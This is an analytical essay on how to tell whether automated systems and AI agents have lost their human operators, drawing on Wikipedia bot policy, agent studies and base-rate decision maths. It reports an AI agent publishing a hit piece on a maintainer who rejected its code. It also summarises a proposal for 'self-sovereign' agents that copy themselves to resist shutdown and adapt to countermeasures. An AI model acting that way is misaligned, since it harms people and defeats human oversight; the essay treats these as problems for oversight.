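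When a small repair is left undone, it is strong evidence that nobody with control of the system is acting, even if users still care about it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Usurp and move phabricator-bug-status to the Toolforge Jobs Framework* describes a tool of about 30 lines of code that had been unstable for years, although a feature on Wikipedia still depended on it. Its maintainer had not edited since 2019 and had left his job at the Wikimedia Foundation. Other people wanted to save the tool but first had to take over his access and replace its keys.

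But a system with an unrepaired fault may still have someone in charge. Yapperbot was created because an older program, Legobot, had stopped sending the same notices. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Yapperbot* (2020), Yapperbot's operator wrote that Legobot had not done this work "for many months". Legobot was not abandoned, however. In April 2025, Wikipedia's core bots page still described it as maintaining lists of discussions, and noted that its current operator was the third person to run it.

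Passwords and keys that no longer work need similar care. During the handover of another tool, a volunteer on Wikimedia Phabricator found a password and a token, for two different services, that both seemed to have stopped working. Nobody had replaced them, perhaps because nothing needed them any more. An expired key is good evidence of neglect only if the system fails without it. The volunteer also tested a different password by logging in with it, and noted that the former maintainer might have received an e-mail about an unknown login. A poorly designed detector could have counted that login as the maintainer's return.

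Overdue updates are weaker evidence of abandonment than a broken key. Melnyk and Inamov say that unattended projects usually don't get the latest security patches, but an operator may deliberately freeze a stable system because an update could break it. Automatic patching causes the opposite error by keeping an abandoned machine up to date. A growing pile of files is also weak evidence, since busy people neglect their logs too. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Clean up NFS disk hogs that are abandoned* lists the maintainers' failure to answer one more message as a reason to clear out a tool's old logs and archive its files.

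A completed repair is better evidence than a missing one, but only if it needed a person. Restarting a program after a crash often doesn't need one, and agents that repair themselves make it harder to judge which repairs do. Rewriting a scraper for a redesigned website or signing a new contract for a data feed has traditionally required someone with the access and the will to keep the system going.

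Evidence from repairs often comes late, because the abandoned systems that still run are mostly those that haven't needed a repair, and they may run for years before they break. A credential that a person must renew every year would shorten the wait. If a program renews it automatically, the renewal doesn't show that anyone is still responsible for the system.

### The owner's activity elsewhere

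An owner who is silent on one system may be active on many others. If the analyst who owns the sales job sent an email this morning, her three years of silence on the job mean little, and somebody can ask her about it. The same silence deserves more attention if she has not used any company account for three months. Owners of healthy automation are usually active elsewhere because they spend their time on work that needs them.

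Wikipedia applies this idea to its bots, the programs that make automatic edits. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, in its version of May 2024, the community withdraws a bot's authorisation if both of these conditions hold:

- The bot's account has had no edits or other logged actions for two years.
- The operator listed for the bot has also had no edits or logged actions for two years.

A notice then goes up for one week on the bots noticeboard and on the operator's talk page, where editors leave messages for each other. After that week, the bot's task approvals expire and it loses its special rights. An operator who returns can ask for a new approval.

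Other parts of the policy make the evidence clearer than it is in most companies. Each bot needs its own account, and operators should not use that account to answer messages, so the bot's edits stay separate from the operator's. The bot's page must name the operator and say whether the bot runs continuously, intermittently or at fixed intervals. The operator must repair any damage the bot causes, and must answer questions about the bot or make sure that somebody else can.

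The rule should produce very few false positives. A quiet bot keeps its approval if its operator has edited one article in the past two years, and a bot that runs once a year keeps its approval because of its own edits. A bot that runs only for an event held every three years could still lose its approval if its operator did nothing else on Wikipedia, but she would have a week to object and could apply again.

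The same caution makes the rule nearly useless for finding abandoned bots that still run. Every edit by the bot restarts its own two-year count, so a bot whose operator has died can keep its authorisation indefinitely. Yapperbot was in this position until it stopped. Dropping the requirement that the bot itself be inactive would identify such bots, but it would also flag bots whose operators maintain them from outside Wikipedia and have no reason to edit.

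Toolforge acts much sooner because its first step, adoption, adds a maintainer and lets the existing ones carry on. The form in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Adoption request for macommune* lets a volunteer ask to become co-maintainer of a tool if it has been broken for 14 days or its maintainers have been inactive for 28. The volunteer must also have notified the maintainers on their talk pages and by e-mail at least 14 days earlier. An editor who is active once a month on average has about a 40 per cent chance of being silent in any given 28 days, so the 28-day condition alone would flag many people who are still around. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Adoption request for fezcollector* (2025) shows that volunteers were still using the procedure in December 2025.

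Toolforge lets a new maintainer take a tool over completely, which it calls usurpation, only after they have adopted the tool and kept it working for at least 90 days. The tool must also have two active maintainers, published code and written instructions, which should make it less likely to lose its next operator in the same way.

The macommune request also shows how a search for the owner can fail. The tool had been broken for about two and a half years. The person who asked to adopt it said he had previously maintained it under an account he used for work at the time. A detector that checked only the old account would have found a broken tool and no active owner, even though he was active under another name and wanted the tool back.

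Being active elsewhere doesn't prove responsibility either. A programmer may edit Wikipedia every day and not intend to work on her old bot ever again. Her activity shows that she could answer a question about the bot, and her answer would settle whether it still has an operator.

### How the evidence ranks

The cloud studies give no basis for ranking this evidence, so the order below is based on reasoning, and on individual cases where the last column mentions them. Evidence ranks higher if a living operator would probably produce it and an absent one could not.

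| Rank | Evidence | Unattended but wanted | Abandoned | Most likely mistake | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair of a fault that matters and needs a person | Somebody repairs it | It stays broken | The operator doesn't know about the fault or doesn't mind it | Reasoning; Yapperbot and Legobot |
| 2 | Response to an alert or an end date | Somebody answers or renews | No answer | The message goes to the wrong place | Reasoning |
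| 3 | The owner's activity elsewhere | Usually active | Often silent everywhere | The owner uses another name, or is active but has given up the system | Reasoning; macommune |
| 4 | A declared purpose, schedule or team | Explains the silence | The same text may remain | The declaration is out of date | Reasoning; Kim and colleagues on annotations |
| 5 | Departure of the owner on record | Sometimes | Often | A colleague has taken over without registering | Reasoning; Legobot's three operators |
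| 6 | The owner's inactivity on the system itself | Usual | Always | A stable system gives its owner nothing to do | Reasoning; the repair model |

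## How AI agents change the evidence

A script repeats the same steps until a person changes them, so repairs, edits and replies have usually been signs that a person was involved. An AI agent can revise its own method, write messages and choose its next task, which weakens some of the best evidence that a system has an operator. However, agents also ask for help in ways that scripts don't.

### One redesigned website

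*LiveWeb-IE* (2026), a benchmark for programs that extract information from live web pages, compares the January 2018 and November 2025 versions of a page from the DPLA, an American digital library. The article titles, images and links were the same, but the layout and underlying structure had changed.

Suppose a scraper and an agent both collect those titles. The scraper follows a rule such as "take the second heading in the third box", so after the redesign it stores empty rows until somebody rewrites the rule. The agent's instruction is "list the title and link of every article", and it can search the new layout for them. If both operators are still around, the scraper's operator repairs it and the agent's operator doesn't need to do anything. If both have died, the scraper stays broken, but the agent may carry on as before.

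How often agents manage this is uncertain. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests web agents on past versions of websites and reports that high-level plans refined by people usually remain valid when a site changes. But an agent may still fail to carry out a sound plan. The paper also proposes generating new training data when a site changes, which suggests that agents don't cope with every redesign.

In the earlier invented example, the 1,000 faulty jobs could be scrapers broken by a redesign. Of these, 50 are abandoned, and operators repair 90 per cent of the others within a month. The same redesign also affects 1,000 agents, 50 of them abandoned. The agents work round the change in 80 per cent of cases, whether or not they have an operator, and operators repair 90 per cent of what remains.

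| After a month | Scrapers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Broken, with an operator | 95 | 19 |
| Broken, abandoned | 50 | 10 |
| Working, with an operator | 855 | 931 |
| Working, abandoned | 0 | 40 |

In both columns, about 34 per cent of the broken systems are abandoned. A lasting fault is therefore equally strong evidence of abandonment for an agent as for a scraper, but it reveals only 10 of the 50 abandoned agents, compared with all 50 abandoned scrapers. The difference is larger among working systems. A scraper that works after the redesign must have been repaired by somebody, so it is not abandoned, whereas 4 per cent of working agents are abandoned, hardly fewer than the 5 per cent before the redesign.

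The faults that remain may even be more revealing, because fixing some of them takes permission rather than skill. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code stopped itself, it was to request missing credentials or access 12 per cent of the time and to request approval 11 per cent of the time. A living operator can often supply a password in a minute, so a request left unanswered for a month is strong evidence of abandonment, but only for agents that stop and ask.

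### Traces that resemble a person's

In February 2026 an AI agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Willison (2026) reports that after the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the proposal, the account replied with a link to a blog post criticising him. Human contributors leave the same kinds of evidence.

Shambaugh's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, said the agent's owner was unknown. The operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a social experiment and had switched the agent between several AI models. People who encountered the agent on GitHub could not see these changes. Concluding from the missing name that the operator was gone would have been a false positive.

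Human-like traces can also cause a detector to miss an abandoned agent. An agent with access to its owner's mailbox can send messages from her address, so someone checking whether she is active elsewhere may mistake the agent's activity for hers. Wikipedia avoids this by requiring a separate account for each bot, but an owner who connects an agent to her personal accounts loses that separation.

An administrator who e-mails to ask whether anybody still needs an agent might get a yes from the agent itself. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* answered routine e-mails themselves and consulted their owners about unusual or suspicious ones. A phone call, or a confirmation that requires the owner's own login, would be harder for the agent to answer by accident.

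Logs need similar care because automatic inputs can look like a person's. According to *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), the agent framework NanoClaw puts scheduled tasks in the same queue as ordinary inputs and passes both to the model in the same way. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's heartbeats run by default in the same session as the user's conversation. A busy session therefore doesn't show that its owner has used it.

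Anthropic ran into this problem when it used Claude to judge whether a person was involved in individual agent actions. Manual checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic estimates that 73 per cent of actions appear to have a human in the loop, and it treats this figure as an upper bound because of the bias. A detector of abandoned agents with the same bias would miss some of them, but its errors in judging human involvement would cause few false alarms.

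### Posting rhythms on Moltbook

Researchers have tried to identify human involvement from timing alone. Their main source is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent posts at regular intervals when a timer wakes it and at irregular ones when a person prompts it. He measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap, which is 0 if every gap is the same. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which he took as a sign of human influence.

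*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that strict regularity shows automation but objects that irregularity doesn't prove a person was involved. An agent may post irregularly because it responds to mentions, reaches a usage limit, runs on a laptop that its owner closes, or wakes up and decides not to post. Skipped posts alone can change how an agent is classified. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its wake-ups scores 0.71, which puts it outside Li's autonomous group even though no person intervened. To stay in that group, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

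Measurements in *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) also support this. The paper examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting at the end of a 40-day period. It classed 99 as irregular, although many acted at intervals of less than a minute, far too fast for a person. It used a different threshold from Li's and included comments, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

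Li's best test was the restart of Moltbook after a security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours. The paper contradicts itself about what happened, so the restart can't show which agents still had an attentive operator. It could have done so if every agent had needed a new login from its owner, much as Toolforge's move to a new scheduler exposed Yapperbot. Li writes in one passage that agents with regular schedules had to wait for their owners to log them in again, but in another that they needed no manual work and came back before the human-operated ones.

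Both studies also found that most agents became inactive. Li reports that 474 of 629 regular posters published nothing more in a later period, and suggests that their owners had abandoned many of them as experiments. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 92.7 per cent of agents with five or more actions as stopped. They counted an agent as stopped after two days without a post or comment, so an agent that posts once a week had about a 71 per cent chance of being included. Owners may also have switched off the agents that stopped, so these figures do not show how many abandoned agents still run.

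Figures from Moltbook give some idea of how much attention a healthy agent gets. Li cites a finding by security researchers at Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents claimed by the platform, or roughly 88 each. An operator who checked one of her 88 agents every day would get to each of them only once every 88 days, so they would all come within two days of being flagged under a ninety-day inactivity limit.

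### Goals without a due date

A detector can wait until an annual job is next due to see whether anyone attends to it, but an agent told to "keep improving this model" has no due date and its work is never finished. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ran machine-learning experiments for more than 30 days. In its most successful project, it tried over 200 configurations in several weeks, but most of the improvement came in the first 50 experiments. An operator might reasonably let it continue for small gains, or might have stopped reading the results long before, and the later experiments would look much the same in the log either way.

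The choice of task is no more informative. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes the overnight session mentioned earlier, in which the agent picked its work from built-in routines. If it inspected the network one night and wrote a report the next, the change would not show that anybody had redirected it. Without a record of what the operator wanted, a detector also could not tell that the agent had drifted from its purpose.

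An operator can supply the missing end date by scheduling a review of the goal or setting a spending limit that she must renew by hand. An agent that has spent its budget and received no more is then like a job that has passed its end date without renewal.

### The help that agents still need

*Agents of Chaos* provides the best-known evidence that apparently autonomous agents depend on people. In February 2026 its researchers ran OpenClaw agents around the clock, each on its own virtual machine, with e-mail, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs were meant to let the agents act without a prompt.

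These mechanisms often failed. Most actions that looked autonomous still involved a person who had noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its e-mail. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* applied this finding to the experiment generally, but a revised version limits it to the time before 10 February, when an OpenClaw upgrade fixed the scheduling errors. The revised timeline starts on 2 February, so the finding covers little more than the first week. Even after the upgrade, the agents rarely scheduled work for themselves unless their owners told them to.

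Setting up a routine also took repeated attention. An agent told to check its e-mail and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered, and its owner had to refine the instruction over several days. The experiment can't show how much attention such agents normally get, because its participants were there to interact with them.

If agents need this much help, long silent runs should be rare. Whether such a run is strong evidence of abandonment depends on the kind of help they need. An agent that needs a restart stops if nobody provides one, so an abandoned agent is no more likely than any other to survive a long period without restarts. But an agent can keep running without new instructions, so a long run without them can be stronger evidence of abandonment.

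Suppose each kind of help is due once a month on average, at random times. The table shows the chance that an agent runs for three months without any human contact:

| Help that the agent normally gets | Operator still present | Operator gone from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts only | 5% | 5% |
| New instructions only | 5% | 100% |
| Both | 0.25% | 5% |

If the operator visits only to restart the agent, the silent run is equally likely whether or not the operator has gone. If the operator also visits to give new instructions, or visits only for that, the run is twenty times as likely if the operator has gone. So when a detector applies the earlier silence formula to an agent that is still running, λ should count only the visits that the agent could have done without. Restarts matter when an agent has stopped, since a living operator would probably have started it again.

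### How long agents run between human inputs

Later evidence has made the picture in *Agents of Chaos* partly out of date. In *Deep Researcher Agent*, the operators gave their agent directions about once every three to five days, mainly to change the course of the research, and left the daily decisions to the agent. If operators give one direction every four days and 5 per cent of them disappear each year, the silence formula gives even odds that an operator has disappeared once the silence has lasted about a month. The evidence comes from a single deployment by the system's own developers during active projects, so it may not apply to an agent that a company leaves to do routine work.

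The agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (May 2026) ran every 20 minutes for a week and completed about 400 sessions each. The researchers still restarted sessions by hand when a server ran short of resources or a platform's usage limit interfered.

The larger datasets don't directly measure how long agents run unattended. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build and run agents, found that 68 per cent of deployed agents take fewer than ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 47 per cent take fewer than five. These figures are in steps, not hours, and the person who intervenes may be a customer rather than someone who can stop the system.

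Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. All these figures come from interactive sessions, in which a user is normally nearby, as do those in a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026.

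The most relevant agents here are in Anthropic's other dataset, which records requests from customers' own software. Its most autonomous uses included automated health checks during heartbeats and cryptocurrency trading. But Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into one agent's history, so it can't calculate how long any of these agents ran without human involvement. A model provider may therefore process every request an abandoned agent makes without being able to recognise the agent.

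Neither these studies nor the accounts of Moltbook and MJ Rathbun (the agent behind the crabby-rathbun account) document an AI agent that kept running after its operator had died, left or lost interest. The studies weren't designed to find one, so we can infer little from this about how many exist. Yapperbot is the closest case, but it was a conventional bot. MJ Rathbun turned out to have an operator.

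### Agents launched without an operator

Some developers may want an agent to have no continuing operator. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such an agent by four properties:

- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
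- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategy or tools when conditions change.

They expect agents to acquire these properties in stages. At the first level, a sponsor pays the bills and can end the agent by withdrawing its access. At the second, the agent's expected income covers its operating costs, but its host can still switch it off. At the third, it can create new copies faster than others remove them. At the fourth, it also adapts to countermeasures, and its developer can "launch and detach".

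This is a proposal about what developers could build by combining existing tools. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that fully self-sovereign agents don't yet exist and cite only partial examples. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun is a project in which agents reproduce and compete. Most such systems depend on a single source of income, typically issuing a novelty cryptocurrency.

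There is little evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their operating costs. The paper cites a developer who reported that his agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. It also gives an operating cost of about $1 an hour for one inexpensive model, or about $168 for a week of continuous use. The two figures come from different systems, so they don't show that any agent has broken even.

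If somebody builds an agent that even its developer can't control, asking whether its silence is deliberate or a sign of abandonment won't classify it. Suppose a developer launches the agent, destroys her keys and never looks at it again. The silence is deliberate, but the agent also meets the definition of an abandoned system because nobody directs it, answers for it or intends to return. Even if a detector found the developer alive and willing to talk, she couldn't stop the agent. Another developer might read her agent's logs every morning and have no more control over it than a stranger has.

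An agent's financial arrangements are better evidence of whether somebody is behind it than silence is. Qu and colleagues describe agents with independent wallets, agents that share a wallet with their developer, and agents that pay the developer part of their surplus. A developer who shares a wallet with an agent can hinder it by withdrawing money, so she has kept some control. They expect the arrangements that profit developers to appear first, so early examples may well have somebody behind them. If an agent was designed to run without an operator, flagging it isn't a false positive, but it doesn't reveal a lost operator either.

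### A fictional rule for declaring an owner gone

Hu and Fangting imagine a standard, ERC-42424, to prevent agents from losing their owners. It is fictional, dated 20 February 2035, and no blockchain enforces it. It requires every agent to have a human owner or a community in charge, and an heir who can take over. The succession starts when the owner dies or loses control of the wallet, or when a decentralised autonomous organisation (a group that governs by members' votes) can no longer gather enough votes to act.

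The list does not include an individual owner's silence. A living owner who ignores her agent for five years would keep it if proof of death means a death certificate or reliable witnesses. But the fictional standard deliberately leaves the form of proof open, and one option is a dead-man switch, which acts when a person fails to give a regular sign of life. With that option, an owner who forgot to respond would count as dead, as she would under an inactivity limit.

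False reports of death are another danger. In the story, attackers buy three false attestations, the registry declares a woman dead on Tuesday, her agents have a new owner on Wednesday, and she finds out on Thursday. The designers respond by requiring several independent witnesses, delaying the transfer and letting the owner cancel it by proving that she is alive. This protects an owner who is paying attention, but if the delay were two weeks, an owner who checks her agents once a year would probably miss the chance to cancel.

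The standard protects groups less than individuals. If most members of an organisation are alive but no longer vote, their agent counts as abandoned, even if a few members still look after it every day.

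## How many false positives detection can tolerate

The rarer abandoned systems are among those an administrator examines, the less she can trust a flag. A detector can do well in a trial where a third or more of the machines are idle, yet most of its flags can be wrong in a company where one system in a hundred is abandoned.

### From 750 machines to a million systems

iCSI, the IBM tool that judges machines by their purpose, provides figures for an illustration. According to Kim and colleagues, 81 per cent of its "active" verdicts were correct. Taken at face value, this and their other published figures imply the following counts:

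| | Flagged as inactive | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 231 | 90 | 321 |
| In use | 47 | 382 | 429 |
| Total | 278 | 472 | 750 |

iCSI therefore had a detection rate of 72 per cent (231 of 321) and a false-positive rate of 11 per cent (47 of 429). About 83 per cent of its flags were right, which owes a lot to the sample, since 43 per cent of the machines were idle.

Suppose that a detector of abandoned systems had the same two rates and examined a million systems, 1 per cent of them abandoned. It would find about 7,200 of the 10,000 abandoned systems, but it would also flag about 11 per cent of the other 990,000, or about 108,000 systems that have an operator. Precision would be about 6 per cent, so about 15 of every 16 flags would be wrong. (The other reading of iCSI's figures, with a detection rate of 64 per cent, also gives a precision of about 6 per cent.) This is an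 illustration, because iCSI looks for idle machines and nobody has measured either rate for abandoned systems.

At these rates, an abandoned system is 6.6 times as likely to be flagged as a system with an operator, so a flag multiplies the odds of abandonment by 6.6. The detector is no worse than before, but if the odds start at 1 to 99, a flag raises them only to 6.6 to 99. The table shows how precision falls as the base rate falls, and how low the false-positive rate would have to be for half the flags to be correct if the detection rate stayed at 72 per cent.

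| Base rate | Precision at iCSI's rates | False-positive rate at which half the flags are right |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 83% | 54% |
| 10% | 42% | 8% |
| 1% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.07% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach the lower rate and still catch most intrusions.

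Abandoned systems are probably a larger share of all systems than intrusions are of log records, so a detector of abandonment doesn't need a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000. But Axelsson also found that reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more intrusions, and the same applies to abandoned systems. In the million-system example, finding all 10,000 abandoned systems would raise precision from 6 to 8 per cent, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 12 per cent.

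Repeating the same test a month later would do little to reduce false positives, because a healthy standby server will still look idle. A different kind of evidence can help a lot. Suppose the owner on record has left for 80 per cent of the abandoned systems but only 10 per cent of the others. If the detector examines only systems whose owner has left, it raises about 5,800 correct flags and 10,800 false ones, and precision rises to 35 per cent, but it finds 58 per cent of the abandoned systems instead of 72. The calculation assumes that the detector is no more likely to flag a healthy system if its owner has left. That assumption would be false for a detector that counts logins.

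### What is known about the base rate

The best-known figure for neglected machines is that 30 per cent of servers do no useful work. Koomey and Taylor (2015) supported it in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’*, using data on nearly 4,000 physical servers in North America. They called a server "comatose" if it had delivered no information or computing services for six months or more. They applied the 30 per cent to an industry count of 35 million servers and estimated that about 10 million were comatose worldwide.

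The servers belonged to customers of TSO Logic, which sells software for making data centres more efficient, so they weren't a random sample of the world's servers. These customers may have had more waste than most companies, which would be a reason to buy the software, or less, because they were already paying attention to the problem.

Two years later, Koomey and Taylor (2017), in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, reported on about four times as many servers. At companies that had not yet tried to remove comatose machines, about 25 per cent of physical servers were comatose. About 30 per cent of the virtual machines in the sample were too. They advised caution until much larger samples were available. They described the data as covering six months, but the 5,760 fifteen-minute intervals in their definitions add up to only 60 days. If the shorter period is right, some servers that run a quarterly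 job may have counted as comatose.

Even a perfect count of comatose servers would not give the base rate of abandonment. A server counted as comatose only if it showed no activity at all, which excludes most abandoned agents that still run, including the dead trader's.

Comatose servers also often have an operator. In the four data centres that Koomey and Taylor followed from 2014 to 2015, the comatose share fell from 34 to 8 per cent after managers saw the figures and acted on them. Somebody therefore had the authority to remove most of those servers but had not known or cared that they were useless.

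Counts of unused machines differ widely. Microsoft found about 15 per cent of its machines unused when it moved its computing to Azure, compared with 43 per cent in the iCSI sample, so a company can't safely rely on another company's figure even for the share of machines that are unused.

There appears to be no published estimate of how many AI agents have lost their operator, though some recent figures could be mistaken for one. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance press release, describes a survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 82 per cent said they had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and only 21 per cent had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells products for securing agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

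The 82 per cent is a share of organisations, not of agents. If 100 companies have 1,000 agents each and 82 of them each discover one unknown agent, 0.08 per cent of the agents were unknown. If they each discover 100, the share is 8.2 per cent. An agent unknown to the security team may also have an attentive operator elsewhere in the company. According to the survey, unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation and scripting environments, where an employee may have built one for her own work and be using it every day.

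A registry of agents on public blockchains can lead to a different mistake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 170,000 agents registered under ERC-8004, a standard that gives agents a public identity and a record of customer feedback. Only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had both a valid description file and at least one working address for reaching the agent.

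Xiong and colleagues conclude that most registrations are placeholders that never became active agents, so it would be wrong to call the remaining 85 to 97 per cent abandoned. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of registrations had no link to a description file, and nearly half came from transactions that registered several agents at once. Any agents that have outlived their owners may well be among the small minority with a working address.

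To count lost operators directly, researchers first have to find them. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) looked for the people behind agents on Moltbook. Of 30,076 agents that ran on a regular schedule, 2,525 had both enough data and a user identifiable through a linked X account. The researchers tried to recruit the users of 100 of these agents, offering $30 for an interview, and 11 people completed one. Most people ignore interview requests from strangers, so the missing replies are almost no evidence of abandonment. Traces that agents leave in computing infrastructure might offer another way to count lost operators, but according to *Signals in the Noise*, these traces remain largely unexplored.

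A company can measure its own base rate. It could choose 500 systems at random, including ones that no detector has flagged, and have someone trace each system's operator, by phone if necessary. If 5 are abandoned, the best estimate is 1 per cent, and the true figure is probably between 0.3 and 2.3 per cent. At iCSI's rates, that range corresponds to a precision between 2 and 13 per cent. The estimate is rough, but it would be enough to show that the company should not delete anything because of a flag alone.

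### When a flag justifies action

A precision of 6 per cent would be quite acceptable for a tool that sends e-mails but terrible for one that deletes machines, because deleting a machine by mistake does more harm than sending an unnecessary e-mail.

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged system is abandoned. Let *C* be the loss from acting on a system that has an operator, and *D* the loss from leaving an abandoned system alone. To keep the calculation simple, assume that acting on an abandoned system prevents all of *D* and causes no other loss, and that leaving alone a system that has an operator causes no loss.

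If the administrator acts, she loses C whenever the system has an operator, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*)C. If she does nothing, her expected cost is *p*D. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)C is less than *p*D, which rearranges to:

**p > C / (C + D)**

Suppose that leaving an abandoned system alone costs $1,000 on average, which covers a year of hosting and a small chance that an intruder uses its credentials. The other costs in this table are also invented:

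| Action | Cost if the system has an operator (C) | Act if *p* is above | False flags tolerable for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner | $5, a few minutes of her time | 0.5% | 200 |
| Suspend, with everything kept | $200, a short outage and the work of restoring | 17% | 5 |
| Delete, with no copy | $20,000, rebuilding the system and its data | 95% | 0.05 |

The threshold also determines how high the false-positive rate can be before acting on every flag costs more than it saves. With a detection rate of 72 per cent, the limits are:

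| Action | If 1% of systems are abandoned | If 0.1% are abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner | No limit | 14% |
| Suspend | 3.6% | 0.36% |
| Delete | 0.04% | 0.004% |

iCSI's 11 per cent would be good enough for sending queries in both populations. It is three times too high for suspending systems in the first and about 300 times too high for deleting them. "No limit" means that asking the owner of every system would still save money, although asking only about flagged systems would save more.

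These limits treat all flags alike. A detector that gives each system a probability can choose an action based on that probability, and iCSI does something similar. It recommends termination only if a machine meets its strict rule or scores 0 on the classifier. For inactive machines with higher scores, it recommends suspension, or a smaller machine if significant programs are running. When Kim and colleagues estimate iCSI's savings, they penalize mistaken terminations most and mistaken resizing least, but they don't publish the values. A company with irreplaceable data would need to choose its own penalties.

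The five-dollar cost of a query covers the owner's time but not the effect of many pointless questions on her willingness to answer the next one. Axelsson believed that if only a small share of alarms were real, a security officer would quickly learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate. He mentions old security lore that the time to get around a burglar alarm is during the day, when false alarms have made the guards careless. An owner who has to confirm every month that she still wants her sales job to run may stop reading the messages, and a missing reply would then be much weaker evidence that she has abandoned it.

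*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same difficulty for companies that look for hackers. Acting on every signal costs too much because of false alarms, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies that use waiting times. For abandoned systems, an administrator can use the waiting time to act in steps, starting with the smallest action and using each result to decide whether to take the next.

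In the million-system example, suppose she asks about every flagged system and nine in ten operators reply. She then suspends the systems nobody replied about, and nine in ten of the remaining operators claim theirs. Nobody claims an abandoned system at either stage.

| Systems left after | Abandoned | With an operator | Share abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag | 7,200 | 108,000 | 6% |
| An unanswered query | 7,200 | 10,800 | 40% |
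| An unclaimed suspension | 7,200 | 1,080 | 87% |

The unanswered query justifies suspending the agent, because the threshold for suspension is 17 per cent. If nobody claims the agent after it is suspended, the probability that it is abandoned is 87 per cent, which is still below the 95 per cent threshold for deleting it without a copy. If the administrator keeps a copy, and this reduces the cost of a wrong deletion from $20,000 to $2,000, the threshold falls to 67 per cent and she can delete the agent.

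The real figures would probably be worse. An operator who ignores e-mails may be on leave or have moved to another department, and either could also keep her from noticing the suspension. The second stage would then remove fewer than nine in ten of the remaining mistakes.

### Dangerous agents

An abandoned agent that can move money or control other systems could do far more than $1,000 of damage. If D is $1 million and the other costs stay the same, the threshold for suspension drops to 0.02 per cent and the threshold for deletion to 2 per cent. A flag that is right 6 per cent of the time would then seem to justify deleting the agent.

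The formula compares each action with doing nothing, not with milder actions, so it doesn't show whether deletion is better than suspension. If suspension stops the agent as reliably as deletion, it prevents the same loss, and a mistaken suspension does a hundredth of the harm of a mistaken deletion. Deletion is worth considering only if a suspended agent could restart itself or somebody else could restart it.

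A threshold of 0.02 per cent is also below the 1 per cent base rate, so the formula would suspend every such agent, flagged or not. An administrator who gets this result should recheck C, the cost of suspending an agent by mistake. An agent with access to a million dollars probably does work that a company would miss, so C would be more than $200. If C is $50,000, the threshold is about 5 per cent. The probability that a flagged agent is abandoned, 6 per cent, is just above that threshold, and the probability for an unflagged agent is far below it.

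A more basic objection to lowering the threshold for dangerous agents is that a dangerous agent may need stopping whether or not it has an operator. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists incidents from this year in which agents had unauthorised effects while known companies were running them.

The formula leaves this out because it assumes that a system with an operator does no harm. Let E be the expected harm from leaving such a system running. The threshold then becomes (C − E) / (C − E + D). As E rises towards C, the threshold falls to zero, and once E exceeds C, the administrator should suspend the agent even if she is sure it has an operator. For example, if suspending an agent costs $50,000 and leaving it running would cause $60,000 of damage even under its operator's supervision, finding out whether it is abandoned would not change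 the decision.

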